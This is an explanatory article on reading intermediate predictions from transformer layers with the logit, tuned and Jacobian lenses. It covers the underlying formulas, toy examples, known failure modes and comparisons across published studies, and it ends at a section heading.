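# Logit lens and layer-wise entropy: reading intermediate answers out of transformer language models

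## How a transformer builds a prediction layer by layer

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Nearly all well-known language models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017 in which the text passes through a stack of layers. The small model used as an example below has six layers, and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has 126. In ordinary use, the model's final step turns only the last layer's state into a prediction. The earlier states have the same dimensions, so an analyst can apply that step to any of them and see which words get the highest probabilities. This is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described in *interpreting GPT* (2020). Layer-wise entropy measures how widely the resulting probabilities are spread at each layer.

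A lens is any fixed map from a state inside the model to probabilities over its vocabulary, and a readout is the set of probabilities that a lens gives at one layer. How to interpret a readout depends on how the layers process the text.

### From text to hidden states

A model works on tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of common words and fragments of rarer ones. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has 50,257 of them. The space before a word usually belongs to the token, so "Paris" with a leading space and "Paris" without one are separate entries. Longer words can take several tokens. Llama-3.1-70B needs four for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). A lens ranks individual tokens, so it can show only a fragment of such a word at any one position.

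*LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) uses the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". Pythia-70M, an open research model with about 70 million parameters and six layers, splits it into eight tokens, one per word. The model looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers fixed by training. (In the largest GPT-2, the list has 1,600 entries.) Each layer then adds to the vector at each position. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and position is called a hidden state. At the start, the hidden state at the final "of" encodes little more than the word "of".

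Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP). The attention block moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights for that position and every earlier one, takes the weighted average of vectors derived from their hidden states, and adds the result to the residual stream. Several such computations, called heads, run in parallel. Because attention excludes later positions, the position of "Japan" cannot receive information from "city", but the final "of" can receive information from the whole prompt. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It expands the position's vector into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function, shrinks it back to the original length and adds the result to the residual stream.

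Written out for one position, with a for the attention block's output and m for the feed-forward block's, layer ℓ does this:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

The two blocks run side by side on the same input in some models and one after the other in others, but the sum has this form either way. Any hidden state therefore equals the original token vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) infer that this additive structure preserves information across depth. This slightly overstates the case, because a layer can add the negative of what an earlier layer wrote, and they themselves report middle layers whose updates override what was there.

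The best-known account of how a fact about Japan would reach the final "of" comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple", in a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J. Early feed-forward blocks add information about the subject's attributes at the subject's last token ("Music"). Attention then brings information about the relation ("is owned by") to the last position, and at higher layers it extracts the matching attribute from the subject. To test this, they cut the attention links into the last position, a few layers at a time. Cutting the links from the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Cutting the links from the other words at earlier layers lowered it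 by 35–45%. They saw attention heads extract the attribute in about 70% of predictions, which leaves the rest unexplained. A six-layer model may find Tokyo by the same route, but that is a guess.

### From the last hidden state to a probability

The model turns the last hidden state into scores in two steps. First, final normalisation brings the vector back to a standard size, since the residual stream can grow as layers add to it. LayerNorm, the older version, subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm skips the mean and divides by the root mean square. Both then apply a learned scale to each entry. Next, the model multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the normalised state is that token's score, or logit.

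Logits can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so logits of 3, 2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. A lead of one logit always means a probability about 2.7 times as high. The whole final step, with W_U for the unembedding matrix and h_L for the last hidden state, is

p = softmax(W_U · norm(h_L))

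Because the hidden state is a sum and the unembedding matrix is linear, the logits are also a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes this decomposition, in which each attention head and feed-forward block contributes directly to each token's score. Normalisation complicates this because its divisor depends on the whole vector. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the divisor as a constant for any given input. Reading an earlier layer then amounts to leaving out what the later layers would have added. However, the early state was not necessarily meant for the unembedding matrix and is often a poor fit for it.

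For the Japan prompt, applying the final step after each of the six layers gives the top tokens "such", "producing", "business", "capital", "Tokyo" and "Tokyo", in that order. The answer therefore first ranks top at layer 5 and remains there at layer 6. But Okada and colleagues report that its final probability is only 0.082. More than nine tenths of the probability lies on other tokens, which a chart showing only the top token at each layer would hide.

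The model also makes a prediction at every other position. After "the" its top token is "capital", and after "city" it is "of". A statement about what a model predicts at some layer therefore also has to name the position, which is usually the last one for a question with a one-word answer. To produce longer text, software appends a chosen token to the prompt and runs the model again.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) fed Wikipedia passages to four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time at the first layer, compared with 33% at the last. The model replaced almost 80% of those first-layer predictions before the last layer. They conclude that early layers predict common tokens and later layers refine those predictions.

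The claim about the earliest layers needs some care because Gupta and colleagues used a tuned lens. This lens applies a trained correction at each layer, and part of that correction is a constant that does not depend on the input. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that in the early layers of one of Anthropic's Claude models, this constant accounted for the tuned lens's entire advantage over the logit lens. A constant that favoured common words would produce results much like those Gupta and colleagues reported. They checked the lens and stand by their interpretation.

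Lombardo and colleagues divide the layers of eight models into three stretches. In roughly the first fifth, candidates for the next token appear in the residual stream. The middle three fifths determine which candidate ranks highest, and the last fifth writes that candidate in a form that the unembedding matrix can decode. Deeper models mostly have a longer middle stretch.

### Entropy, KL divergence and AUROC

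Shannon entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is: H(p) = −Σ p log p, summed over all tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token has the same probability, which for GPT-2's vocabulary gives 15.6 bits. If four cities are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one city has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, it is 0.24 bits.

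KL divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are equal, but it is not a true distance because swapping P and Q can change the result. With P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.5), D(P‖Q) is 0.53 bits and D(Q‖P) is 0.74 bits, so a reported figure is hard to interpret without knowing which distribution came first.

AUROC measures how well a detector separates two groups, for instance false answers from true ones. If the detector scores answers by how likely they are to be false, its AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false answer scores higher than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the false answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and the true ones 0.7 and 0.2, the false answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A user can't tell from the AUROC what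 score threshold to use for flagging answers, or how many false alarms to expect at that threshold.

### Two things people call an intermediate answer

Suppose a model has to name the capital of a country, and a readout at layer 20 ranks some city first. That city is a provisional answer to the question in the prompt, and later layers may keep it or replace it.

Suppose the prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. To get to "8", the model may first have to work out "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. Gurnee and colleagues found "spider" in the middle layers of a Claude model on this question. The word is an intermediate step and would make no sense as the answer.

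An analyst who sees the top token change from "spider" to "8" across layers and records a change of answer has mistaken an intermediate step for a rival answer. Some leading tokens are neither. "Business" and "capital", in the Japan example, are words that could follow "the city of" in some other sentence.

Whether a provisional answer changes between layers depends on what counts as the same answer. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tracks "Paris" with and without its leading space on the prompt "The capital of France is". The form without the space ranks first around layers 20–25, then drops sharply, and the form with the space ends up first. The top token therefore changes late, even though both tokens name the same city. The mid-layer peak appears only with the new lens that the paper proposes, not with the logit lens on the same prompt.

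The natural choice for reading a provisional answer is a lens that stays close to the model's own output, such as the logit lens or the tuned lens. The Jacobian lens is better suited to unspoken steps, because it estimates what a hidden state tends to make the model output now or later, averaged over many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues compared all three. The tuned lens matched the model's final prediction best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens matched it worst through most of the network. The Jacobian lens recovered unspoken steps best on all six sets of test prompts, while the tuned lens recovered almost nothing on two of them. The Jacobian lens's inventors ran this test themselves, and its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step questions like the spider one. Still, the tuned lens's weakness on unspoken steps makes sense, because it is trained to match the final output,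 which doesn't contain those words.

### Why anyone reads them, and what access it takes

One reason to read out intermediate predictions is to see at which layer the top-ranked token stops changing. Gupta and colleagues found that punctuation and words like "the" become the top-ranked token at shallower layers than nouns and verbs do, and that in an answer of several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token requires the most layers. If the top-ranked token stops changing well before the last layer, it may be possible to skip the remaining layers.

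Another reason to read the intermediate layers is to find out whether a better answer ranked first earlier. If a model ranks the right city first at layer 20 but outputs the wrong one, that is a different failure from one where the right city never rose in the ranking, and it probably needs a different fix.

The third is trust. A fluent answer looks the same whether or not the model had good grounds for it, but people hope that the path through the layers differs. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) stresses that the residual stream is the only channel through which a transformer's components communicate across layers and positions. Any internal sign of uncertainty that affects the output therefore has to pass through it. Whether a measure as simple as entropy detects that sign has to be tested. Lincroft and colleagues warn that a readout shows information present in a hidden state, but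 later layers may depend on something that never appears among the readout's top tokens.

These methods require access to the model's weights, or at least its hidden states. A chat window or an ordinary commercial interface returns only text, sometimes with probabilities for the final tokens, which is not enough. Gurnee and colleagues could study Claude because they work at Anthropic, but outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on the same models. Open-weight models are much easier to study. Pythia-70M runs in a web browser. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared research service, runs models as large as Llama-3.1-405B remotely and lets users inspect their hidden states. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, offers ready-made Jacobian lenses for 36 models, the largest a Llama with 70 billion parameters.

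## Projecting a hidden state onto the vocabulary

The logit lens needs one ordinary run of the model and no training. While the model processes the prompt, the analyst's code stores the hidden state at every layer. It then puts each stored state through the model's own final step: it applies the final normalisation, multiplies by the unembedding matrix and takes the softmax. The readout at layer ℓ is

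readout_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

In pseudocode, for one position in the prompt:

```
states = run_and_store(model, prompt)     # states[l] = hidden states after layer l
for l in 1 ... L:
    h = states[l][position]
    readout[l] = softmax(W_U @ final_norm(h))
check that readout[L] equals the model's own output
```

At the last layer, the lens does the same computation as the model's final step, so its readout must equal the model's real output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why models use words that the prompt forbids, checks that the two match for every prompt. A mismatch usually means a bug. One common bug is normalising the last state twice, because some libraries return it already normalised.

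### Where the formula comes from

The last hidden state equals the state at layer ℓ plus everything that the later layers add:

h_L = h_ℓ + Σ_(k>ℓ) (a_k + m_k)

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) derives the logit lens by setting the sum of the later layers' updates to zero, which leaves softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ)). A readout at layer 20 is therefore the output the model would give if every layer from 21 onwards added nothing.

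The model is never trained to decode its intermediate states directly, so the logit lens isn't guaranteed to give a sensible result. The result is sensible to the extent that layer 20 already stores "Paris" along the direction that "Paris" has at the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) states the lens's central assumption, that intermediate layers use the same basis as the last one. This assumption is harmless for some purposes. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses the logit lens to measure how close each state is to one that yields the answer directly. A tuned lens would not measure this, because it compensates for what later layers will do.

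The derivation also requires the residual stream to be a plain sum. This holds in most current models, because each block normalises a copy of the stream and adds its output to the original. Some older models normalise the stream itself after every addition, which breaks the sum. Belrose and colleagues left one of Meta's OPT models out of their measurements for this reason. A newer design, hyper-connections, replaces the single stream with several parallel ones that the model mixes at each layer. The hidden state is then a matrix, and *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and don't transfer directly.

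### A toy model with three tokens

In an example model, hidden states have two entries and the vocabulary has three tokens. The rows of the unembedding matrix are (2, 0) for "Paris", (0, 2) for "London" and (1, 1) for "the". The final normalisation divides the hidden state by its root mean square and has no learned scale.

| Hidden state | After normalisation | Logits: Paris, London, the | Probabilities: Paris, London, the |
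|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2, 2, 2 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| (3, 1) | (1.34, 0.45) | 2.68, 0.89, 1.79 | 0.63, 0.11, 0.26 |
| (6, 2) | (1.34, 0.45) | 2.68, 0.89, 1.79 | 0.63, 0.11, 0.26 |

Suppose the state is (1, 1) before the last layer, and the last layer adds (2, 0). The model then gives Paris a probability of 0.63. Applying the lens one layer earlier sets the (2, 0) to zero and produces a three-way tie.

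The states (3, 1) and (6, 2) point in the same direction and differ only in length. Normalisation removes this difference, so their readouts are identical, and a lens cannot show how long a state is. Without normalisation, Paris would get a probability of 0.87 from (3, 1) and 0.98 from (6, 2).

The same addition of (2, 0) has less effect on a longer stream. Added to (10, 10), it raises Paris only from 0.33 to 0.40. Because the stream grows over the layers, a late block has to add a larger vector than an early one to move the readout by the same amount.

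### Choices that change the readout

Each position has its own readouts, which analysts usually plot as a heatmap of positions against layers. The last position is the usual choice for analysis. Earlier positions can also be informative, but their readouts need a different interpretation. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, which uses a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the readout at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third at layer 20, though neither word is a likely continuation of "The Eiffel Tower". The layers up to that point have apparently added facts about the tower, much as Geva and colleagues found for other subjects, and the readout reflects those facts.

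Lincroft and colleagues found that the lens works best on prompts where a single predictable token comes next. In a workshop they ran for philosophy students, one participant entered an analogy list that ended in "actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly at several earlier layers, but the top token at the last layer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

Within a layer, the analyst can read the residual stream after the attention block, after the feed-forward block, or at both points. Reading at both points helps separate the effects of the two blocks. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* to find where models that miscount the letters in a word lose the right answer. In models that run the two blocks in parallel, though, a reading between them decodes a sum that no component receives as input.

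An analyst can also project a single block's addition instead of the whole stream. In the toy model, the final state (3, 1) has a root mean square of 2.24. Dividing the last layer's addition, (2, 0), by this number and multiplying by the unembedding matrix gives 1.79 for Paris, 0 for London and 0.89 for "the". These are the layer's contributions to the logits in the table, and the earlier state contributes the remaining 0.89 of each logit. The divisor has to come from the whole stream, because normalising the addition on its own would give (0.02, 0) the same readout as (2, 0), and a block that barely changed the stream would look as decisive as one that determined the answer. The same applies when computing an entropy from a single block's addition.

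A single addition to the residual stream can also be harder to read than the stream itself. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) trained a transformer whose internal units have meanings that are easier to state than usual. In the middle of the network, projecting a unit's output directly onto the vocabulary still gave nothing legible. A tuned lens made the computation behind a completion visible several layers earlier.

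Papers differ most on normalisation, often without comment. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the model's final normalisation at every layer, as the formula above does. nostalgebraist's original post used states after a layer norm but before its learned scale. Datta and colleagues apply what they call the corresponding normalisation, unless the state is already the output of one. Each block has its own normalisation, so this could mean a different scale at each layer. The formula in *LLM Microscope* (2025), a paper on predicting whether answers are correct, has no normalisation.

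In the toy model, leaving out the normalisation changes the probabilities but keeps the order of the tokens. Real models also multiply each entry by a learned scale, which can change the order. If the toy model's scale multiplied the second entry by 4, the state (3, 1) would favour London. Probabilities and entropies from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers treat the normalisation the same way, and the same is sometimes true of ranks.

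### What the lens showed in GPT-2

nostalgebraist developed the method on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, and used the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as the main test text. (A commenter later pointed out that a paper on BERT, an earlier language model, had used essentially the same technique a few months before.) In *interpreting GPT*, the readouts usually start as nonsense. Then come shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and after them better ones, though some of these phases can be missing. After "an aut", the model guessed "oreceptor" before it reached the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it guessed "million" and later a comma, and never settled on the correct "billion". By the middle layers, the token that would eventually win was in most cases already among the leading candidates.

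One example did not fit this gradual pattern. The text explained one thing that people mean when they say "plasma", and a second sentence repeated the words "when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word, but the word ranked poorly until the very last layers, even though repeating a phrase seems easy. The model must have kept some record of the word all along in order to copy it, but the lens did not show that record at the last position. A poor rank at layer 30 is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information at that layer.

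The post originally concluded that GPT-2 discards its input almost at once, because the KL divergence D(final ‖ layer) was huge for the initial token vectors, dropped sharply after the first layer and then declined smoothly. Two readers, Gurkenglas and algon33, suggested measuring D(input ‖ layer) as well. KL divergence is not a distance, so a readout that has moved towards the output need not have moved equally far from the input. D(input ‖ layer) also jumped after the first layer, but by far less. Input tokens often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands in a vocabulary of about 50,000, and the layers preserved the first "plasma" in the prompt especially well. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare words so that later positions can copy them. As a counterexample, the post notes that "G" and "PT" were not well preserved at their first appearance in the GPT-3 abstract.

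A model could rotate its hidden state at every layer and still compute exactly the same thing, but the method would then fail because the unembedding matrix would turn every intermediate state into nonsense. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. First, each layer adds to the stream, so the basis stays the same unless training favors changing it. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights. One change of size 4 adds 16 to the penalty, while four changes of size 1 add only 4 in total. Weight decay therefore favors spreading a computation over many layers in small steps.

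This explains the smooth part of the path better than the sudden jump at the first layer, a limitation acknowledged in the post. One commenter suggested that the jump occurs because the initial vector depends on a single token and the first layer is the first to bring in context. Belrose and colleagues later reported results consistent with both the jump and the smooth part. When they removed one layer at a time from Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, removing the first seriously damaged the model's predictions, while removing any other barely affected them. They also found that nearly every layer's addition pointed slightly in the direction that lowers the model's prediction error. Neither result tests the role of weight decay.

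### Failures measured in 2023

The lens works less well on some models than on GPT-2. In 2021 nostalgebraist tried it on GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, and got little useful information. The proposed fix was to let the model's last layer process the early state before the final step. According to Belrose and colleagues, this only partly helped. In their example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, the readouts were still not interpretable before layer 21.

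They found a different problem in BLOOM-560M, a small version of a multilingual open model, and in Meta's OPT-125M. In more than half the layers, the top token was often the input token. On the Japan prompt, a lens with this fault would show "of" at the final "of" in layer after layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* summarises the evidence as a complete failure on BLOOM and OPT, which is a little strong because the clearest examples come from these two small models.

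Part of the explanation may be that some models, such as GPT-2 and OPT-125M, use one matrix for both input and output, while Pythia has two separate matrices (*Reading Without a Reader*, 2026). With a shared matrix, the initial state at "of" equals the unembedding row for "of", which tends to give "of" a high logit until the layers have added enough to displace it. Models with separate matrices lack this match, and *Representational Capacity* (2026) found that a token's input and output vectors are largely orthogonal in several of them. But a shared matrix can't be the full explanation, because GPT-2 has one too and its readouts almost never look like the input.

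*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found that sharing a matrix made early layers harder to read in OLMo-1B, even though the input and output then use the same code. The paper compared versions of this open model with and without a shared matrix. Even with a tuned lens, the readout at the input was about 9.2 bits of KL divergence from the final output with the shared matrix and 7.0 bits without it.

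A lens can also show plausible words and still be biased. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each layer's readouts over many positions in a large body of text and compared the result with the average of the model's final outputs. The two averages would roughly agree if the readouts were simply less certain versions of the output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, they differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers, which means the lens typically gives the tokens the model predicts only 1/16 to 1/32 of their proper average probability. By comparison, the same measure gives 0.0068 bits between the outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, a model about 75 times the size.

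Belrose and colleagues conclude that such a trajectory can't represent a belief that changes with new evidence. A rational believer's next change of mind is unpredictable, but anyone who knew the lens's bias could predict, on average, how its early readouts would change. If "Paris" rises between layers 10 and 20, part of the rise may come from this bias and occur on every prompt, whatever the right answer is. An analyst can check by applying the lens to the same layers on prompts where Paris is the wrong answer.

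They identify three causes. First, the later layers' additions may not average out to zero, in which case setting them to zero removes something the model relies on. If the last layer of the toy model added (−2, 0) on every prompt, earlier layers would learn to compensate, and a lens on those layers would overrate Paris every time. Second, a few entries of the hidden state can vary far more than the rest. In Pythia-12B, two such entries appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics from there on. Because normalisation divides by the size of the whole vector, a few huge entries also shrink all the others. Third, the way the entries vary together changes gradually with depth, often with a sharp change at the last layer, so the final step may misread earlier states.

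### The lens on models of 2025 and 2026

The early layers of newer models are no easier to read. Gurnee and colleagues compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using prompts that included one whose answer is "red" and whose unstated intermediate step is "Mars". On that prompt, the logit lens produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. Above layer 58, it showed "Mars" and then "red", in the same layers as the Jacobian lens did. On two other prompts, a protein sequence and a face drawn in text characters, the logit lens showed mostly noise at all layers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) interprets Gurnee and colleagues' layer numbers as percentages of depth. If that is right, the logit lens becomes useful on the "Mars" prompt a little over halfway through the model.

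Smaller models behave similarly. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the lens to Google's 34-layer Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The article shows layers 15 to 30. In the lower ones, the lens produces "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), on how models choose between writing systems, analyzes only the last ten layers because earlier readouts can be poorly calibrated. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, calls the lens highly informative for the final third of a network.

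The textbook's explanation is that an early state may hold information, such as word positions, that is orthogonal to the unembedding matrix. Such information would add nothing to any logit. Strict orthogonality is unlikely because the matrix normally has many more rows than the state has entries, so few directions, if any, are orthogonal to every row. But a direction that contributes a little to thousands of unrelated tokens would be just as hard to interpret.

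In the later layers, the plain lens remains competitive with fitted lenses and beats them for some purposes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tests this on steering, which adds a vector to the hidden state at one layer to push the output towards a chosen answer. The paper tried all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B to find the best one for each of five families of prompts. The logit lens identified the best layer, or one nearly as good, in four families. The tuned lens did so only for geography. On analogies, the logit lens pointed to layer 24, the best layer, while the tuned lens pointed to layer 21, where steering had 8% of the effect it had at layer 24. The paper attributes this to steering acting through the same projection that the logit lens measures.

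*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses on 100 yes/no reading questions and found no sign of a significant effect, though the comparison was exploratory and used a single random seed. Researchers also still use the logit lens on large models. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) made it their main tool for studying a 70-billion-parameter model that they had trained to reason in a simple letter-substitution cipher. Gurnee and colleagues, who propose the Jacobian lens as an improvement, still call the logit lens very useful in practice.

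### How to recognise a failing lens

The first check on a logit lens is at the last layer, where it should reproduce the model's own output. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, the logit lens scored only 0.002 on geography prompts at the last layer of a Qwen model, while a tuned lens scored 0.576. Unless the model itself fails at geography, such a low score suggests that the code, or the definition of the score, departs from the model's final step. The paper treats the low score as an artefact that the tuned lens resolves, but training a lens can hide such a fault by compensating for it. Gemma's last layer had a similar anomaly that the tuned lens did not remove, and the paper infers that this layer represents information differently. Comparing the readout with the model's actual output would test that idea more quickly.

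An analyst can detect an echo of the input by plotting the input token's rank at every layer. If the token stays at or near the top well into the network on ordinary prompts, the lens has the problem seen in BLOOM and OPT-125M. This test doesn't work on prompts where the model should repeat a word.

A biased lens ranks the same tokens highest on unrelated prompts, and the bias can make the lens look more accurate than it is. The LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* examined a constant that GPT-2's final step adds to each token's logit regardless of the hidden state. The constant correlates with how common the token is (r = 0.656). Subtracting it worsened the logit lens's rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910, so much of the apparent early success had come from favouring common tokens. The logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers, with or without the constant.

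In other models, the early top tokens are mostly rare. Gupta and colleagues saw this in their logit-lens readouts and attributed it to the vocabulary, which consists mostly of rare tokens. If a lens ranked GPT-2's 50,257 tokens at random, the top one would fall outside the 1,000 most common about 98% of the time. An uninformative readout would therefore produce odd fragments at layer 5 too, and it would be a mistake to look for a hidden meaning in them.

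A readout is hardest to interpret when it shows nothing for most of the network and then changes abruptly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* reports that the forbidden word's probability is close to zero in layers 0 to 21 of a 28-layer model and differs between failures and successes only after that. The paper concludes that the model has not yet activated the word in the early layers. But the logit lens alone cannot rule out that the word is already present in a form that the unembedding matrix cannot decode, as "plasma" must have been in GPT-2.

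## Choosing a fitted lens when the plain projection fails

When the unembedding matrix can't decode a hidden state directly, a fitted lens may help. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix intended to convert it to the form the last layer uses, then applies the model's final step. The analyst computes one matrix per layer, once for each model, either by training it to reproduce the model's output (the tuned lens) or from derivatives that measure how a small change at that layer affects the last one (the Jacobian lens). The two lenses can produce very different words for the same hidden state.

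### The tuned lens

The logit lens assumes that the later layers add nothing. Belrose and colleagues first replaced this zero with a constant vector, b, which stands for whatever the later layers add on average. They then added a matrix, A, because the form in which hidden states store information drifts with depth. For layer ℓ, this gives

readout_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Suppose the last layer of the three-token toy model adds (−2, 0) on every prompt. It turns a state of (3, 1) into (1, 1), so the model outputs a three-way tie. Applied to the state before that layer, the logit lens gives Paris a probability of 0.63, while a tuned lens with b = (−2, 0) gives 0.33, which matches the model's output. If that earlier state instead held its two entries in reverse order, the tuned lens's matrix A could swap them back.

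Training adjusts A and b to minimise the KL divergence D(final ‖ readout) over ordinary text, while the model stays fixed. The target is the model's own output distribution rather than the true next token, so the loss doesn't reward the lens for predicting that token better than the model does.

Each lens starts identical to the logit lens, with A as the identity matrix and b as zero. Belrose and colleagues then train it for 250 steps of gradient descent with momentum, using 2^18 tokens per step, or about 66 million in total. The learning rate starts at 1.0 and falls linearly, and a weight decay of 0.001 keeps the parameters small. Where possible, they use text from the validation set of the model's own pretraining data. Training a full set of lenses takes under an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs.

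The lens keeps the model's unembedding matrix, which saves a lot of training. In the largest GPT-2, that matrix has about 80 million entries, while the lens's matrix A has 2.56 million. Belrose and colleagues also tried training a new unembedding matrix for each layer, but this took considerably more steps and larger batches, and the predictions were often worse.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" measures prediction quality by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely next tokens. The tuned lens had consistently lower perplexity than the logit lens, and its results varied less between independently trained models. It also had much less of the bias towards particular tokens that the logit lens showed in GPT-Neo-2.7B, and it produced interpretable words in that model well before layer 21.

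A tuned lens often works on a model it was not trained for. Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on LLaMA-13B to Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, and compared it with a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On text like LLaMA's training data, the LLaMA lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than the Vicuna lens was. On conversations, they found no significant difference. Lenses also transfer fairly well between neighbouring layers of one model, though less well from layers whose hidden states have a few very large entries to layers without them.

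These results show that the tuned lens predicts the model's output well. But a lens trained to predict that output will use anything in the hidden state that correlates with it, whether or not the model has computed the output by that layer.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues use a measurement instead of training. They measure how the last layer's state would change if the state at layer ℓ changed slightly. For states with d entries, the result is a d × d matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the last state changes with entry j of the state at layer ℓ.

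A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a concept's general effect on the output with its particular use in that prompt. To isolate the general effect, they average over prompts, over the position t where the change occurs, and over every position t′ from t onwards:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)

readout_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The average runs over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to pretraining data. In pseudocode:

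```
for each prompt:
    run the model and store h[l][t] for every layer l and position t
    for i in 1 ... d:
        s = sum of entry i of the last layer's state over all positions
        for each layer l:
            J_prompt[l][row i] = mean over t of (gradient of s w.r.t. h[l][t])
J[l] = mean of J_prompt[l] over prompts
readout[l] = softmax(W_U @ final_norm(J[l] @ h[l][position]))
```

The sum can run over all positions because a change at t cannot affect earlier ones, so their derivatives are zero. The formula uses an average instead of a sum, but the two differ only by a constant factor if every pair of positions counts equally and all prompts have the same length, and the final normalisation removes that factor. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that the published code also skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where hidden states have unusual statistics. For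 Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues take derivatives of the second-to-last layer's state because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix. The Jacobian lens can correct a rotation between layers but not a constant offset, because constants vanish when differentiated. For example, if the last layer of the toy model adds (−2, 0) on every prompt, the derivative of its output with respect to its input is the identity, so the Jacobian lens gives Paris 0.63, the same as the logit lens. The Jacobian lens is therefore likely to predict the output less well than a tuned lens.

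Counting later positions changes what the lens measures. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda illustrates this with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model has already looked up "basketball", though it is a very unlikely next word. A lens that measures only the effect on the next token would give "basketball" little weight there, but one that includes later tokens can pick it up. When Gurnee and colleagues restricted the lens to the current position, it did only mildly better than the logit lens on their tests, so most of the measured advantage seems to come from later positions.

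Fitting takes one forward pass and d backward passes per prompt. For the largest GPT-2, with d = 1,600, the full recipe would need 1.6 million backward passes on short sequences, which software can batch. Far fewer prompts may be enough. On Sonnet 4.5, a lens fitted on 10 prompts already beat the other two lenses at finding unspoken steps, and adding more prompts improved it modestly. Nanda reports fitting a lens for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a very large open model, on four prompts in about an hour with eight H200 GPUs. The software project *JLence* fits lenses for models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on a laptop. It checks them by changing a hidden state slightly and comparing the real effect with the predicted one, and the two agree to within 1–2%.

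### How the lenses compare on one model

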